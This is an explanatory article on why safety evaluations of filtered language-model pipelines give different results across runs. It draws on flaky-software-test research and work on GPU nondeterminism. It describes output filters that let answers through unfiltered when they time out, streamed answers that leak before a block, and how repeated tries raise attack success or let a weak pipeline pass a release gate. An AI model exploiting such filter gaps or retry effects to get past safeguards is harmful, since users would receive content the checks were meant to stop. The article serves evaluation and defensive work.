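# Flaky safety evaluations: finding the sources of run-to-run variation in filtered language-model systems

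## What a flaky safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation tests how a language model responds to harmful requests. Evaluators send it a fixed set of prompts, label each response, and report the refusal rate, which is the share of prompts that go unanswered. The evaluation is flaky when the same prompts, sent to an unchanged system, get different labels on different runs. The word comes from programmers, who use it for tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged code.

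The system under test is often a guarded pipeline, which is a model combined with classifiers that check its input, its output, or both. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all offer such pipelines. A guarded pipeline has more places where a verdict can change than a model on its own.

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a guarded pipeline with a borderline prompt, one that either a worried parent or a poisoner might send. The prompt asks which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The evaluator sends it ten times in one afternoon and changes nothing between runs. Seven runs are labeled "refused" and three "answered". Something differed between the runs, but the evaluator can't tell what it was from the labels alone.

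### From prompt to verdict

The prompt goes first to the input filter, a classifier that scores the text and blocks it if the score crosses a threshold. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, describes filters that rate the probability that content is unsafe on four levels, from negligible to high. The developer chooses the level at which blocking starts. These adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later, so evaluators who keep the default settings are testing a different system from those who turn the filters on. An input filter is unlikely to change its decision between repeats of a prompt, because it scores the same text each time. A change suggests that the score is so close to the threshold that a tiny numerical difference can move it across, or that the filter itself changed or failed to run.

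The model then writes its answer one token at a time, partly at random. It runs on a serving stack, which is the combination of hardware, numerical precision, software and scheduling. Two answers to the same prompt may differ by a word, or one may be a refusal while the other gives the instructions requested.

The model's answer then passes to the output filter. Even if this filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, it can produce label flips (changes in the verdict on one prompt between two runs), because it gets a different text each time. It might pass an answer that only warns against mixing bleach and ammonia, for example, but block one that gives quantities. Flips can also occur when filtering fails. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers the filters around its Azure OpenAI service, the service still returns the answer, unfiltered, if the filtering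 system is down or cannot finish in time, with an error message in one field of the response. A slow filter can therefore turn a block into an answer without any change in settings.

The grader is the program or language model that labels the answer as refused, partly answered or answered. It is part of the test, not part of the pipeline that users interact with. If the grader is a language model, it generates its label by the same partly random process as the model under test, so it can give different labels to identical answers.

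### Tokens, temperature and seeds

The randomness in the model comes from the way it writes. Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token. At each position the model computes a score for every token it knows, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. With z_i for the score of token i and T for the temperature, the probability of that token is

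p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

and the software draws the next token accordingly. Imagine that only two tokens are in the running for the start of the answer, "Sorry" with a score of 2.0 and "Mixing" with 1.5. At a temperature of 1, "Sorry" comes up 62% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 73%, and at 2 it is 56%. At zero the software skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so an answer that opens with "Sorry" will most likely go on as a refusal. One close draw at the start could by itself explain a split of seven against three.

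A seed is the number that starts the random generator behind these draws. The same seed gives the same draws, so an answer should repeat exactly, even at temperature 1, if the token scores also stay the same. But the seed doesn't control the scores, which in practice can shift slightly depending, for instance, on which other requests the server is computing at the same moment. The same draw can then select a different token, and at temperature zero two tokens with nearly equal scores can swap ranks.

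Providers therefore avoid promising fully deterministic outputs. OpenAI offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs for a fixed seed and returns a system fingerprint, an identifier that changes when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year. Microsoft warns that some variation is not unusual even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and that it tends to grow with the permitted length of the answer. That fits the mechanism, since a longer answer has more places to diverge. Anthropic told users of its earlier models that even a temperature of 0.0 would not make results fully deterministic.

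Evaluators cannot request repeatable answers from some recent models. Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's migration guide. AWS's model page, *Claude Fable 5*, requires the temperature to be 1.0 or left unset, and Anthropic tells users of the newer Claude Fable 5.2 to omit the setting. The seed setting may be disappearing too. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that it is deprecated in one of the company's interfaces and missing from another, though a forum post is weak evidence. Evaluators can learn how much such models' answers vary only by sending the same prompt repeatedly.

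### Outcomes that a log should keep apart

Repeating a prompt helps only if the log records what happened in each run. At least six outcomes need separate labels. The last column shows what might have happened in the ten runs of the cleaning-products prompt.

| Outcome | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | The model declined in its own words | 4 |
| Input block | The input filter stopped the prompt before the model received it | 0 |
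| Output block | The output filter stopped the model's answer | 2 |
| Full answer | The user got what the prompt asked for | 2 |
| Partial answer | The user got some of it | 1 |
| Technical error | A timeout, an invalid setting or a server fault | 1 |

The evaluator marked seven of the ten runs "refused". These were four model refusals, two output blocks and one technical error. The error is not evidence of safety, and without it the pipeline withheld an answer in six of nine runs. The model declined in four of those nine, and the output filter blocked two of its five answers. Another pipeline might also reach seven out of ten, but with seven model refusals and no filter blocks. The two pipelines would have equal refusal rates but need entirely different repairs, and loosening the output filters later would lower only the first pipeline's rate.

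Providers report the same event in different ways, so sorting real responses into these rows takes some care. Web services attach a status code to every response, 200 for success and 400 for a request that the server rejects. Microsoft returns a 400 for a blocked prompt but a 200 for a blocked answer, with "content_filter" as the stop reason. Google's Gemini interface returns a 400 for both, and both can carry the error code "safety", so the log may not show which filter acted. Google's Vertex AI cloud platform reports blocked prompts and blocked responses separately. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when the company's classifiers end an answer, the response has a success code and the stop reason "refusal". This is a block in the table's terms. The model's own refusal comes back as ordinary text.

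If a script counts every 400 error as a refusal and sets the temperature to zero on Claude Opus 5, every request will fail with a 400 and the script will wrongly report a refusal rate of 100%.

A blocked answer can also be a partial answer. When a service streams its answers, sending text as soon as it is ready, the user may have read several sentences before the output filter blocks the rest. Microsoft sends text this way in streaming mode, but normally returns none of a blocked answer when streaming is off. A thorough log therefore includes both the block and the amount of text sent before it.

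Automatic retries can cause a test to attribute one model's answer to another. Anthropic advises developers to re-run blocked requests on another Claude model, which is sensible in a product, and requests blocked on Claude Opus 5 for cybersecurity reasons can fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Each repeat also needs a fresh conversation, because continuing after a block without resetting the context leads to further blocks, and the repeats would no longer be independent.

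People sometimes mistake a model's refusal for a filter block. In August 2025, a developer on Microsoft's support forum reported still getting stock apologies instead of answers after switching off the content filters. Jha (2025), a forum moderator on Microsoft's external staff, judged that the refusals likely came from the model itself, in which case changing the filter settings would not have removed them.

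### Random variation and systematic shift

Even with a perfect log, it can be unclear whether more runs would help. Random variation raises the refusal rate in some runs and lowers it in others, so it averages out over repeats. With n independent repeats, the standard deviation of the average shrinks by a factor of √n, so four times as many repeats halve it. A systematic shift moves the rate in the same direction every time, so even a thousand repeats don't reduce it, and the wrong average looks precise.

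Graders can cause such shifts. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes, such as to the style of an answer, could raise a grader's false negative rate, the share of harmful answers that it passes as safe, by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. Every run will overstate the safety of a model that happens to write in a style that raises this rate.

A grader can also be consistently wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders with human labels on 6,442 samples from adversarial tests, in which attackers rework prompts to get past a model's safeguards. On average the graders were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, and they considerably overstated how often the attacks succeeded. This result is about accuracy, not repeatability. A grader that is wrong half the time can still give the same wrong label to the same answer on every run. Repeating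 the evaluation would never expose that error, but checking against human labels would.

Whether a source of error causes a fixed shift or random variation depends partly on how the evaluator spreads the runs. Suppose a provider's servers behave slightly differently from one day to the next. If the evaluator makes all the repeats on a Monday, they share the same shift and the evaluator can't detect it. Spreading the repeats over a month turns the daily differences into random variation that mostly averages out.

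Run-to-run variation matters when a pass mark decides whether a model may be released. Suppose a test has 200 prompts and the pipeline must refuse at least 190 of them, or 95%, for the model to be released. The pipeline always refuses 180 and refuses each of the other 20 with a probability of 0.4, independently of the rest. Its long-run refusal rate is 94%, so it should fail, but it has a 24% chance of passing any single run. If the team re-runs a failed test, up to three runs in all, the chance of at least one pass rises to 57%. This can happen without any dishonesty, since it is natural to re-run a test after a puzzling failure. Variation can also make a pipeline fail when it should pass. If the probability of refusal on the 20 borderline prompts were 0.6, the long-run rate would be 96%, but the pipeline would still fail about one run in eight.

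Averaging many runs would give the right result in both of these cases, but it would not correct for a grader that mistakes one answer in three for a refusal. With that grader, the pipeline that refuses 94% of the time scores 96% on average, so averaging more runs makes it more likely to pass when it should fail.

### Noise at every stage

Researchers who compare attacks and defenses face the same difficulty even without a pass mark. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), a paper in the 2026 programme of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives the most general account of the problem. It argues that many intertwined sources of noise can at times make a fair comparison impossible. Some noise comes from the datasets, which are small and fragmented, and from which researchers draw subsets inconsistently. Some comes from the attack algorithms, because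 toolboxes have bugs and tests use only greedy decoding (temperature zero). Grading adds more, because researchers use different graders, don't check enough results by hand, and conflate attacks that get one try with attacks that get many.

When a pipeline is flaky, an attack's success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If a prompt draws a harmful answer in 20% of independent runs, an attacker who needs only one success has a 20% chance with one try and an 89% chance with ten. One paper could report 20% and another 89% for the same attack on the same model, and a reader who missed the difference in tries would conclude that the second paper's attack was far stronger.

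*Position* uses "noise" broadly, and much of what it covers is systematic. A small set of English prompts has the same slant on every run, and two groups with different graders will keep disagreeing however often each repeats its test. The paper's proposed guidelines therefore address bias as well as noise. *Position* also gives practical reasons for the current state of evaluations, including the engineering work and compute that fairer evaluation requires. A university group with a small budget could reasonably object to running every prompt many times, but it has less reason to object to better logs, since recording a block separately from a refusal takes no extra requests.

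## 201 repairs of flaky software tests, and what carries over

Programmers struggled with flaky tests long before anyone tested language models for safety. Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues (2022), in *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses*, reviewed 560 academic articles on flaky tests and 91 blog posts and other informal sources. Programmers with a flaky test want to know which part of the system made the difference between runs, as does an evaluator whose ten runs split seven to three.

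### Causes in ordinary software

After each code change, developers run regression tests, small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. If the code hasn't changed, the result shouldn't either. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) investigates why the result sometimes changes anyway.

Luo and colleagues started from repairs, because a repair usually reveals what was wrong. The Apache Software Foundation hosts more than 150 open-source projects and keeps a record of every code change, with a short message from the developer. They searched the messages for "intermit" and "flak", got 1,129 hits, and judged that 486 of these changes each fixed a different flaky test. They closely studied 201 of the 486, drawn from 51 projects. One author worked out the cause of the flakiness and another checked the answer. They set aside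 40 cases, most of which they still couldn't understand after hours of work, and grouped the other 161 under ten causes.

The most common cause, with 74 cases, was asynchronous waiting. The test starts something that takes time, such as a request to a server, and tries to use the result before it is ready. One test in the HBase database project started a server, slept for two seconds and then checked that the server was online, so it failed whenever the server was slow to start. The developers removed the flakiness by making the test wait until the server responded instead of sleeping for a fixed time, and they limited the whole test to three minutes.

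Another 32 cases came from concurrency, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. A further 19 came from tests that depended on the order in which they ran. In the Hadoop project, for example, several tests read a file that another test wrote, and failed if they ran before it. These three causes made up 77% of the classified repairs, and each of the other seven caused fewer than 12.

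*Understanding Flaky Tests* (Eck, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) asked 21 Mozilla developers to classify 200 flaky tests that they had fixed themselves. Concurrency and asynchronous waiting were again the most common causes, but the developers also identified four new ones. The largest, with 40 cases, was a "too restrictive range", where a test rejects some correct results because the range of values it accepts is too narrow. The other three were single tests that sometimes ran out of time (18 cases), tests that failed only on particular platforms (10), and whole test suites that ran out of time (4).

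Both studies counted only flakiness that somebody had noticed and fixed. Gruber and Fraser (2022), in *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers*, point out that the number of repairs might not match how often developers run into each cause. Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, avoided this problem by running 876,186 tests from 22,352 Python projects 400 times each, 200 times in a fixed order and 200 times in random orders. They found 7,571 flaky tests, with a very different mix of causes. Order dependence caused 59% of them, and faults in the test infrastructure, such as a failed installation, caused 28%. In a sample of 100 from the remaining 13%, networking caused 42, randomness caused 37, and asynchronous waiting, the most common cause at Apache, caused three.

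Some of this difference may come from the programming language, since most of the Apache projects used Java. But the method probably matters too, because repair-based counts in other languages are closer to the Apache count. *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025) attributes 58% of 53 repaired tests to asynchronous waiting and concurrency. An evaluator who investigates only the most puzzling label flips could similarly misjudge how common each cause is.

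### Counterparts in a guarded pipeline

The table pairs each cause with its nearest counterpart in a safety test and gives the number of cases in the Apache and Mozilla studies. Mozilla's developers could name more than one cause per test. The published Apache counts add up to 163, two more than the 161 classified repairs. "Documented" means a provider or a study describes the mechanism, though not necessarily how often it changes a verdict. "Analogy" means the match is based only on resemblance.

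| Cause | Apache | Mozilla | Counterpart in a safety test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous waiting | 74 | 52 | A filter runs out of time and the answer goes out unfiltered | Documented |
| Concurrency | 32 | 61 | A streamed answer races its output filter, and the user reads part of it before the block | Documented |
| Order dependence | 19 | 22 | State left over from one prompt changes the verdict on a later one | Documented within a conversation, analogy between conversations |
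| Resource leak | 11 | 14 | A long test uses up a quota, and the last prompts fail | Analogy |
| Network | 10 | 0 | The script logs a dropped connection as a refusal | Analogy |
| Time | 5 | 4 | The model's instructions include the date, which changes at midnight | Analogy |
| Input and output | 4 | 0 | The grader reads a file before the answer in it is complete | Analogy |
| Randomness | 4 | 3 | The model draws a different token, or the grader a different label | Documented |
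| Floating-point operations | 3 | 6 | Rounding error swaps two tokens with nearly equal scores | Documented |
| Unordered collections | 1 | 0 | Answers arrive out of order and the script matches them to the wrong prompts | Analogy |
| Too restrictive range | – | 40 | A filter's score lies right next to its threshold | Analogy |
| Test case timeout | – | 18 | One answer hits a time limit and counts as partial | Analogy |
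| Platform dependency | – | 10 | The provider changes the configuration of its servers | Documented |
| Test suite timeout | – | 4 | The run stops before it reaches the last prompts | Analogy |

Several of the documented rows are based on Microsoft's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own guides. For state shared between separate conversations, such as a cache or a risk score attached to an account, the only support is the analogy with flaky software tests.

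The evidence on graders comes from a study of flaky tests, *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026), which used three language models to sort 559 bug reports by cause. Each model labelled every report five times at temperature zero, and gave the same label at least four times out of five in just over 88% of cases. A grader that sorts answers into refused, partly answered and answered does much the same task.

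A too restrictive range in a test is only loosely comparable to a filter threshold. Mozilla's tests were rejecting correct results, so the developers usually corrected the check or allowed larger differences. A filter's threshold sets how much risk to accept, so moving it changes the pipeline instead of repairing the test. A grader that recognizes refusals by a fixed list of phrases, and misses one worded differently, would be a closer match.

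### Tools for tracing a flip

The simplest way to detect a flaky test is to rerun it. According to Luo and colleagues, Google reran a failing test ten times on the same code and labeled it flaky if it passed even once. A few reruns will miss a test that rarely changes its result, and Gruber and colleagues estimated that it takes 170 runs on average to be 95% confident that a passing test isn't flaky. In a safety evaluation, a rerun means sending the same prompt again in a fresh conversation and keeping every verdict.

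Evaluators should also rerun tests that pass. Gruber and Fraser describe a habit among developers of accepting passing tests and rerunning only the failing ones. A safety team with the same habit would recheck every harmful answer but accept every refusal, so it would miss a prompt that is refused on the first run but answered on one run in four.

*DeFlaker* (Bell, Legunsen and colleagues, 2018) presented a tool that can detect flaky tests without rerunning them. It uses code coverage, a record of which parts of a program each test executes. If a test starts failing after a change but didn't execute any of the changed code, the change can't have caused the failure, and DeFlaker marks the test as flaky. It caught 95.5% of confirmed flaky tests, compared with 23% for the standard detector in Maven, a tool for building Java programs. Of DeFlaker's alarms, 1.5% were false.

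In a guarded pipeline, a log of the stages that each prompt passed through could serve as the coverage record. Suppose a team changes only its output filter, and the next day a prompt that the input filter used to block gets an answer. Changing the output filter couldn't have let the prompt reach the model, so the team should look for flakiness or an unannounced change further upstream. This reasoning doesn't help when the team changes the model itself, because every prompt that gets past the input filter runs through the model.

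To find order dependence, Lam, Oei and colleagues (2019), in *iDFlakies*, shuffled the tests. Their tool works in three steps:

1. It runs the tests in their original order to make sure that they all pass.
2. It runs them repeatedly in random orders, 20 times by default.
3. When a test fails, it replays the failing order up to that test, and then the original order up to the same test.

If the test fails again in the first replay and passes in the second, the tool classifies it as order-dependent. Otherwise, the failure has some other cause. Lam and colleagues found 422 flaky tests in 82 projects this way, and 50.5% of them were order-dependent.

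An evaluator can shuffle prompts in the same way, but replaying each order only once can mislead. Suppose a model answers a prompt half the time, whatever came before it. If it answers in a shuffled run, there is a one-in-four chance that it will answer again when the shuffled order is replayed and refuse when the original order is replayed, which would make the prompt look order-dependent. Software tests have this problem too, and Lam and colleagues' tool reclassified 29 tests that it had first labeled order-dependent. For a language model, the evaluator should replay both orders many times and compare the refusal rates.

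Varying the computing resources can expose other causes. Lam and colleagues describe a test with a two-second limit that passed or failed on the same machine depending on how busy it was. The developers interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) wanted tools to rerun tests under diverse system configurations. A safety evaluator could repeat the prompts at busy and quiet hours, in different data centers or, if the evaluator runs the model, on different hardware.

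Gruber and colleagues divided the 200 runs in each kind of test order into ten blocks of 20. Each block ran without interruption on one machine, with the blocks hours apart and spread over different machines. If a test's result changed only between blocks, they blamed the infrastructure. If it changed within a block, they blamed the project's own code. A safety evaluator can use the same blocks but has to compare refusal rates between them, because a sampled model will give mixed results on a borderline prompt within almost any block. Refusals in about 10 of 20 runs in every block suggest that the variation comes from sampling, while 18 of 20 on Monday and 4 of 20 on Tuesday suggest that something in the serving stack, the filters or the grader changed overnight.

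The last tool, quarantine, sets a flaky test aside without finding the cause. Gruber and Fraser describe it as automatically filing a bug report and moving the test to a separate suite, so that it no longer holds up other work. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2022) calls quarantined tests technical debt, something to be fixed later, and finds that developers fully fixed 82% of flaky tests instead of quarantining, skipping or deleting them.

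Quarantine is riskier in a safety evaluation, because the flaky prompts are often the ones on which the pipeline is weakest. The pipeline described earlier has a long-run refusal rate of 94%, just below the pass mark of 95%. If the team quarantines the 20 borderline prompts, the pipeline scores 100% on the other 180 and passes. The team can study the borderline prompts separately, as long as they stay in the overall rate.

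### When tests fail together

The tools above mostly examine one test at a time. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, asked instead whether flaky tests fail together. They reanalyzed data from 24 Java projects whose test suites other researchers had each run 10,000 times. For every pair of flaky tests in a project, they compared the sets of runs in which the tests failed, A and B, using the Jaccard distance:

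J(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here |A ∩ B| is the number of runs in which both tests failed, and |A ∪ B| is the number in which at least one did. If one test fails in runs 52, 901 and 5810, and another fails in those three and two more, the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A distance of 0 means the tests always failed together, and 1 means they never did. An algorithm then clustered the tests that had small distances between them.

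Of the 810 flaky tests, 606 (75%) belonged to a cluster, and the average cluster had 13.5 tests. Only 10 of the 22 projects with flaky tests had any clusters. A single cluster in the Alluxio project contained 113 tests, and without it the average size falls to about 11.

Tests that fail in the same runs probably have a common cause. Two tests in the Ambari project failed in exactly the same 8 of 10,000 runs, which could hardly happen by chance, and both gave a "connection refused" error. Parry and colleagues read the error messages for all 45 clusters of tests that failed together, and found network problems in 25 and trouble with an outside service or library in 14. One repair could therefore fix many tests. Failures look less clustered in Berndt and colleagues' data from the SAP HANA database, where 78% of the bug reports concerned only one test. But that figure depends on how developers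 filed their reports, and they may not have noticed which tests failed together.

An evaluator can look for clusters by recording which runs produced a harmful answer to each prompt. If a dozen unrelated prompts get answers in the same three runs and refusals in the rest, a filter outage or a fault in the serving stack is a more plausible explanation than sampling, because the model samples tokens separately for each prompt. If the log shows that all of those prompts went from output blocks to full answers, the output filter is the most likely cause. Clusters also make single runs less reliable than they look, because a fault that affects 13 of 200 prompts moves the refusal rate by 6.5 percentage points.

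The Jaccard distance can mislead here, however. It works well for software tests that rarely fail, since two rare failures seldom coincide by chance, but borderline prompts may get answers often. If two prompts independently get answers in 90% of runs, the distance between them will be about 0.18, and they will look closely related. Comparing the overlap with what chance would produce is safer. Two unrelated prompts that each get answers in 30 of 100 runs should share about nine of those runs. If two prompts with those answer rates share 28, the evaluator should look for a common cause.

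### Where the analogy breaks down

Luo and colleagues suggest viewing a flaky test as a bug in the test code, because the test should give the same result every time. But a language model at an ordinary temperature is random by design. If it refuses a prompt in 70 of 100 runs, a refusal rate of about 70% is the right description of its behavior, and a test that returned the same verdict every time would leave out the other 30 runs. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, compare the varying results of AI agents to flaky tests, but add that correctness for such systems is often "distributional rather than point-valued", which means the evaluator has to judge the whole spread of answers.

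When randomness made a test flaky at Mozilla, the developers replaced the random function with a predictable one. The equivalent for a language model is to set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the variation but also means testing a system that users may never use. Luo and colleagues' advice carries over better. They recommend varying the seed from run to run but controlling it, so that developers can reproduce any single run. Where a model accepts a seed, this preserves the spread of answers and makes a surprising one easier to replay.

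The analogy holds well for most of the components around the model. Evaluators expect the filters, the script and the grader to handle identical text the same way, so when they don't, it makes sense to look for a defect and fix it. Some of the model's own flips are defects too. If a pipeline gives out instructions for making a nerve agent once in fifty runs, it has a fault, however random the model is meant to be. Flaky software tests also often expose real faults. In Luo and colleagues' sample, 24% of the repairs changed the program under test as well as the test, and 94% of those fixed a real bug in the program.

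### Retrying until it passes

Many programming teams rerun a failed test and accept it if it passes once. This can be reasonable if a slow server rather than the code caused the failure, although Gruber and colleagues warn that it can also hide real bugs. In a safety evaluation, accepting a single pass after a failure gives badly misleading results.

Suppose the model answers a prompt harmfully half the time, and the evaluator allows three tries and accepts any refusal as a pass. The prompt fails only if all three tries produce a harmful answer, which has a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%. So it passes 87.5% of the time. Yet if a thousand users each send the prompt once, about 500 of them will get a harmful answer. In general, if the pipeline refuses a prompt with probability r, the chance of at least one refusal in k independent tries is

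1 − (1 − r)^k

which approaches 1 as k grows, unless the pipeline never refuses at all. With ten tries, even a prompt that the pipeline answers 80% of the time will pass in 89% of tests.

The effect on a whole test is larger still. If the evaluator allows up to three tries for every prompt in the 200-prompt test, each of the 20 borderline prompts has a 78% chance of passing instead of 40%. The reported refusal rate rises from 94% to about 98%, and the pipeline's chance of passing the test rises from 24% to 99.9%.

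Retries are legitimate when a run produces no verdict, for example because the connection dropped before any text arrived. The evaluator can then send the prompt again and record both attempts. But an answer that went out unfiltered because the filter was too slow still counts as an answer, because the user received it.

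## One prompt run 1,000 times at temperature zero

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported an experiment in which the same prompt got different answers across runs at temperature zero. The answers should have been identical, because there is no random draw at that setting. The post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, appeared on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*.

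The post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. Nowrin's course slides of the same name report that the runs produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* adds that 992 runs then continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City".

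Both correctly describe Feynman's birthplace. This first split explains little of the variety. No complete answer appeared more than 78 times, so the 992 runs that still agreed at token 103 must have split many times afterwards.

### How other people's requests change an answer

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of the post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰. In the common 64-bit format, the next number a computer can store above 10²⁰ is 16,384 higher, so 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds back to 10²⁰. Calculating from left to right therefore gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

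A language model computes its token scores from many long sums, usually in less precise number formats such as BF16, a common 16-bit format. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result. The numbers are 1.0, 0.0016 and 0.0027, and neighboring BF16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers to 1.0 one at a time leaves it at 1.0, because each is less than half that gap. Adding them to each other first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078.

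The order the computer uses can depend on how busy the server is. GPUs, the chips that run most large models, work most efficiently on many requests at once, so the server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. A batch might hold three requests at night and sixty in the afternoon. A user can't see or control the other requests.

A GPU runs small programs called kernels on many cores in parallel. In a large batch, each core has enough work to do complete sums. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may cut a long sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and add up the partial results. Nowrin describes a matrix multiplication that divides into only 64 blocks of work, too few to occupy a GPU with more than 64 cores. Cutting up the sum changes the order of addition, just as if 0.0016 and 0.0027 had been added on a separate core. A computation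 is batch-invariant if its result for one request doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch, and ordinary kernels don't guarantee this.

The content of the other requests in a batch matters as well as their number. In *BlockLock*, a paper on repeatable inference, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) kept the batch size the same and changed only the other prompts. Across five models, two runs of the same prompt gave identical text just 52.59% of the time. In ordinary batching, the software pads short prompts to the length of the longest one, so another user's long prompt changes the shape of the computation for the rest of the batch.

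The resulting differences are tiny, and they change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. When the same question was run under a different configuration, "know" had a probability of 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. At temperature zero, the model therefore wrote "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. It was then continuing two different texts, so the answers could diverge more even without further rounding differences.

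Near-ties are rare, but a long answer has many positions where one can occur. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the two highest scores at 2.6 million positions in the answers of three models. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions. Moving to another type of GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 in BF16. If 1% of gaps are below 0.1, roughly 0.6% are below 0.063. Since a shift widens a gap as often as it narrows it, about 0.3% of tokens would change. At that rate, an answer of 100 tokens has a 26% chance of at least one change, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 95% chance. These are rough estimates for a change of GPU. When Cooper and colleagues used one GPU and varied only the make-up of the batches, up to 25% of the answers they compared were different.

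### The older explanation

Before the post, most people who wrote about the problem blamed the GPU's parallel cores. In an operation called an atomic add, each core adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The cores finish in a different order each time, so the rounding would vary from run to run even on a server with no other users. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog entry about the post, Willison (2025) says he had accepted this explanation too.

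He and colleagues agree that atomic adds have this effect, but argue that they hardly ever occur when a model writes an answer. In a passage quoted by Willison, they write that the forward pass, the computation that produces the next token's scores, usually contains "not a single atomic add". According to Nowrin, this is because a batch usually provides enough work for each core to complete whole sums by itself, and where the software does split a sum, it can combine the pieces in a fixed order with little loss of speed. A server that received the same batch twice would therefore compute exactly the same scores. Answers vary because the traffic from other users varies, and this would happen on ordinary processors as well as on GPUs.

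To test their explanation, the team replaced the kernels that do long sums with batch-invariant versions, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused the variation. It doesn't quite settle why the order varied, because the new kernels would also have removed any atomic adds in the old ones.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, separated the two explanations better. They ran each text twice alone and then in a batch. In their valid experiments, the top token never changed between the two solo runs. Moving to a batch of 32 changed it at 62 of 32,640 positions in a small Qwen model. If cores finishing in random order had caused these changes, some of the solo runs should have differed too.

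However, Qi and colleagues ran one prompt at a time on an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, and still got more than one answer at temperature zero. At the 280th token, one score dropped from 24.625 to 24.5, a single step in BF16 at that size, and a different token scored highest. Switching off one of NVIDIA's ready-made attention kernels removed the variation. They don't say whether that kernel used atomic adds, since finding out would take evidence from inside it. The older explanation also holds for some of the computation in training. *DASH* (2026), a paper on reproducible training, describes a step in which cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, unless the developer accepts a slower version with a fixed order.

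An evaluator who runs the model can check which case applies by sending the same batch twice, but one successful check isn't enough. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, texts of 512 tokens gave exactly the same scores at every batch size. At 384 tokens, batches of 32 made no difference to the gap between the top two scores, but batches of 8 or 16 changed it at more than half of positions. An evaluator who tried only 512-token prompts would wrongly conclude that the server was batch-invariant.

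### Precision, probability and the size of the effect

If rounding is the cause, a format with more digits should help. BF16 stores 7 fraction bits per number, FP16 stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. In FP32 the sum of 1.0, 0.0016 and 0.0027 is the same in both orders.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on mathematics and programming problems. They ran every test under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32.

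The paper's summary describes this result as "up to 9% variation", but 9.15 points is a standard deviation, so the difference between the best and worst scores must have been larger. The examination has only 30 problems, however, so 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three of them. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. FP16 reduced variation less reliably than FP32, and for one model it gave more variation on the AIME problems than BF16 did. All of these figures include the effect of changing hardware, so they are more relevant to two laboratories trying to reproduce each other's results than to one laboratory repeating a test on the same server.

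Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty isolated the effect of precision on a single GPU. The smallest change in the score gap was exactly 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16, and 8,192 times larger in FP16 than in FP32. These ratios, 2³ and 2¹³, are the ones expected from the bit counts. Batching changed the top token at 320 of 32,640 positions in BF16, at 45 in FP16 and at none in FP32.

Higher precision makes changed tokens rarer, but no level of precision eliminates them. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of gaps below a small value is roughly proportional to that value, so reducing rounding error tenfold leaves about a tenth as many changed tokens.

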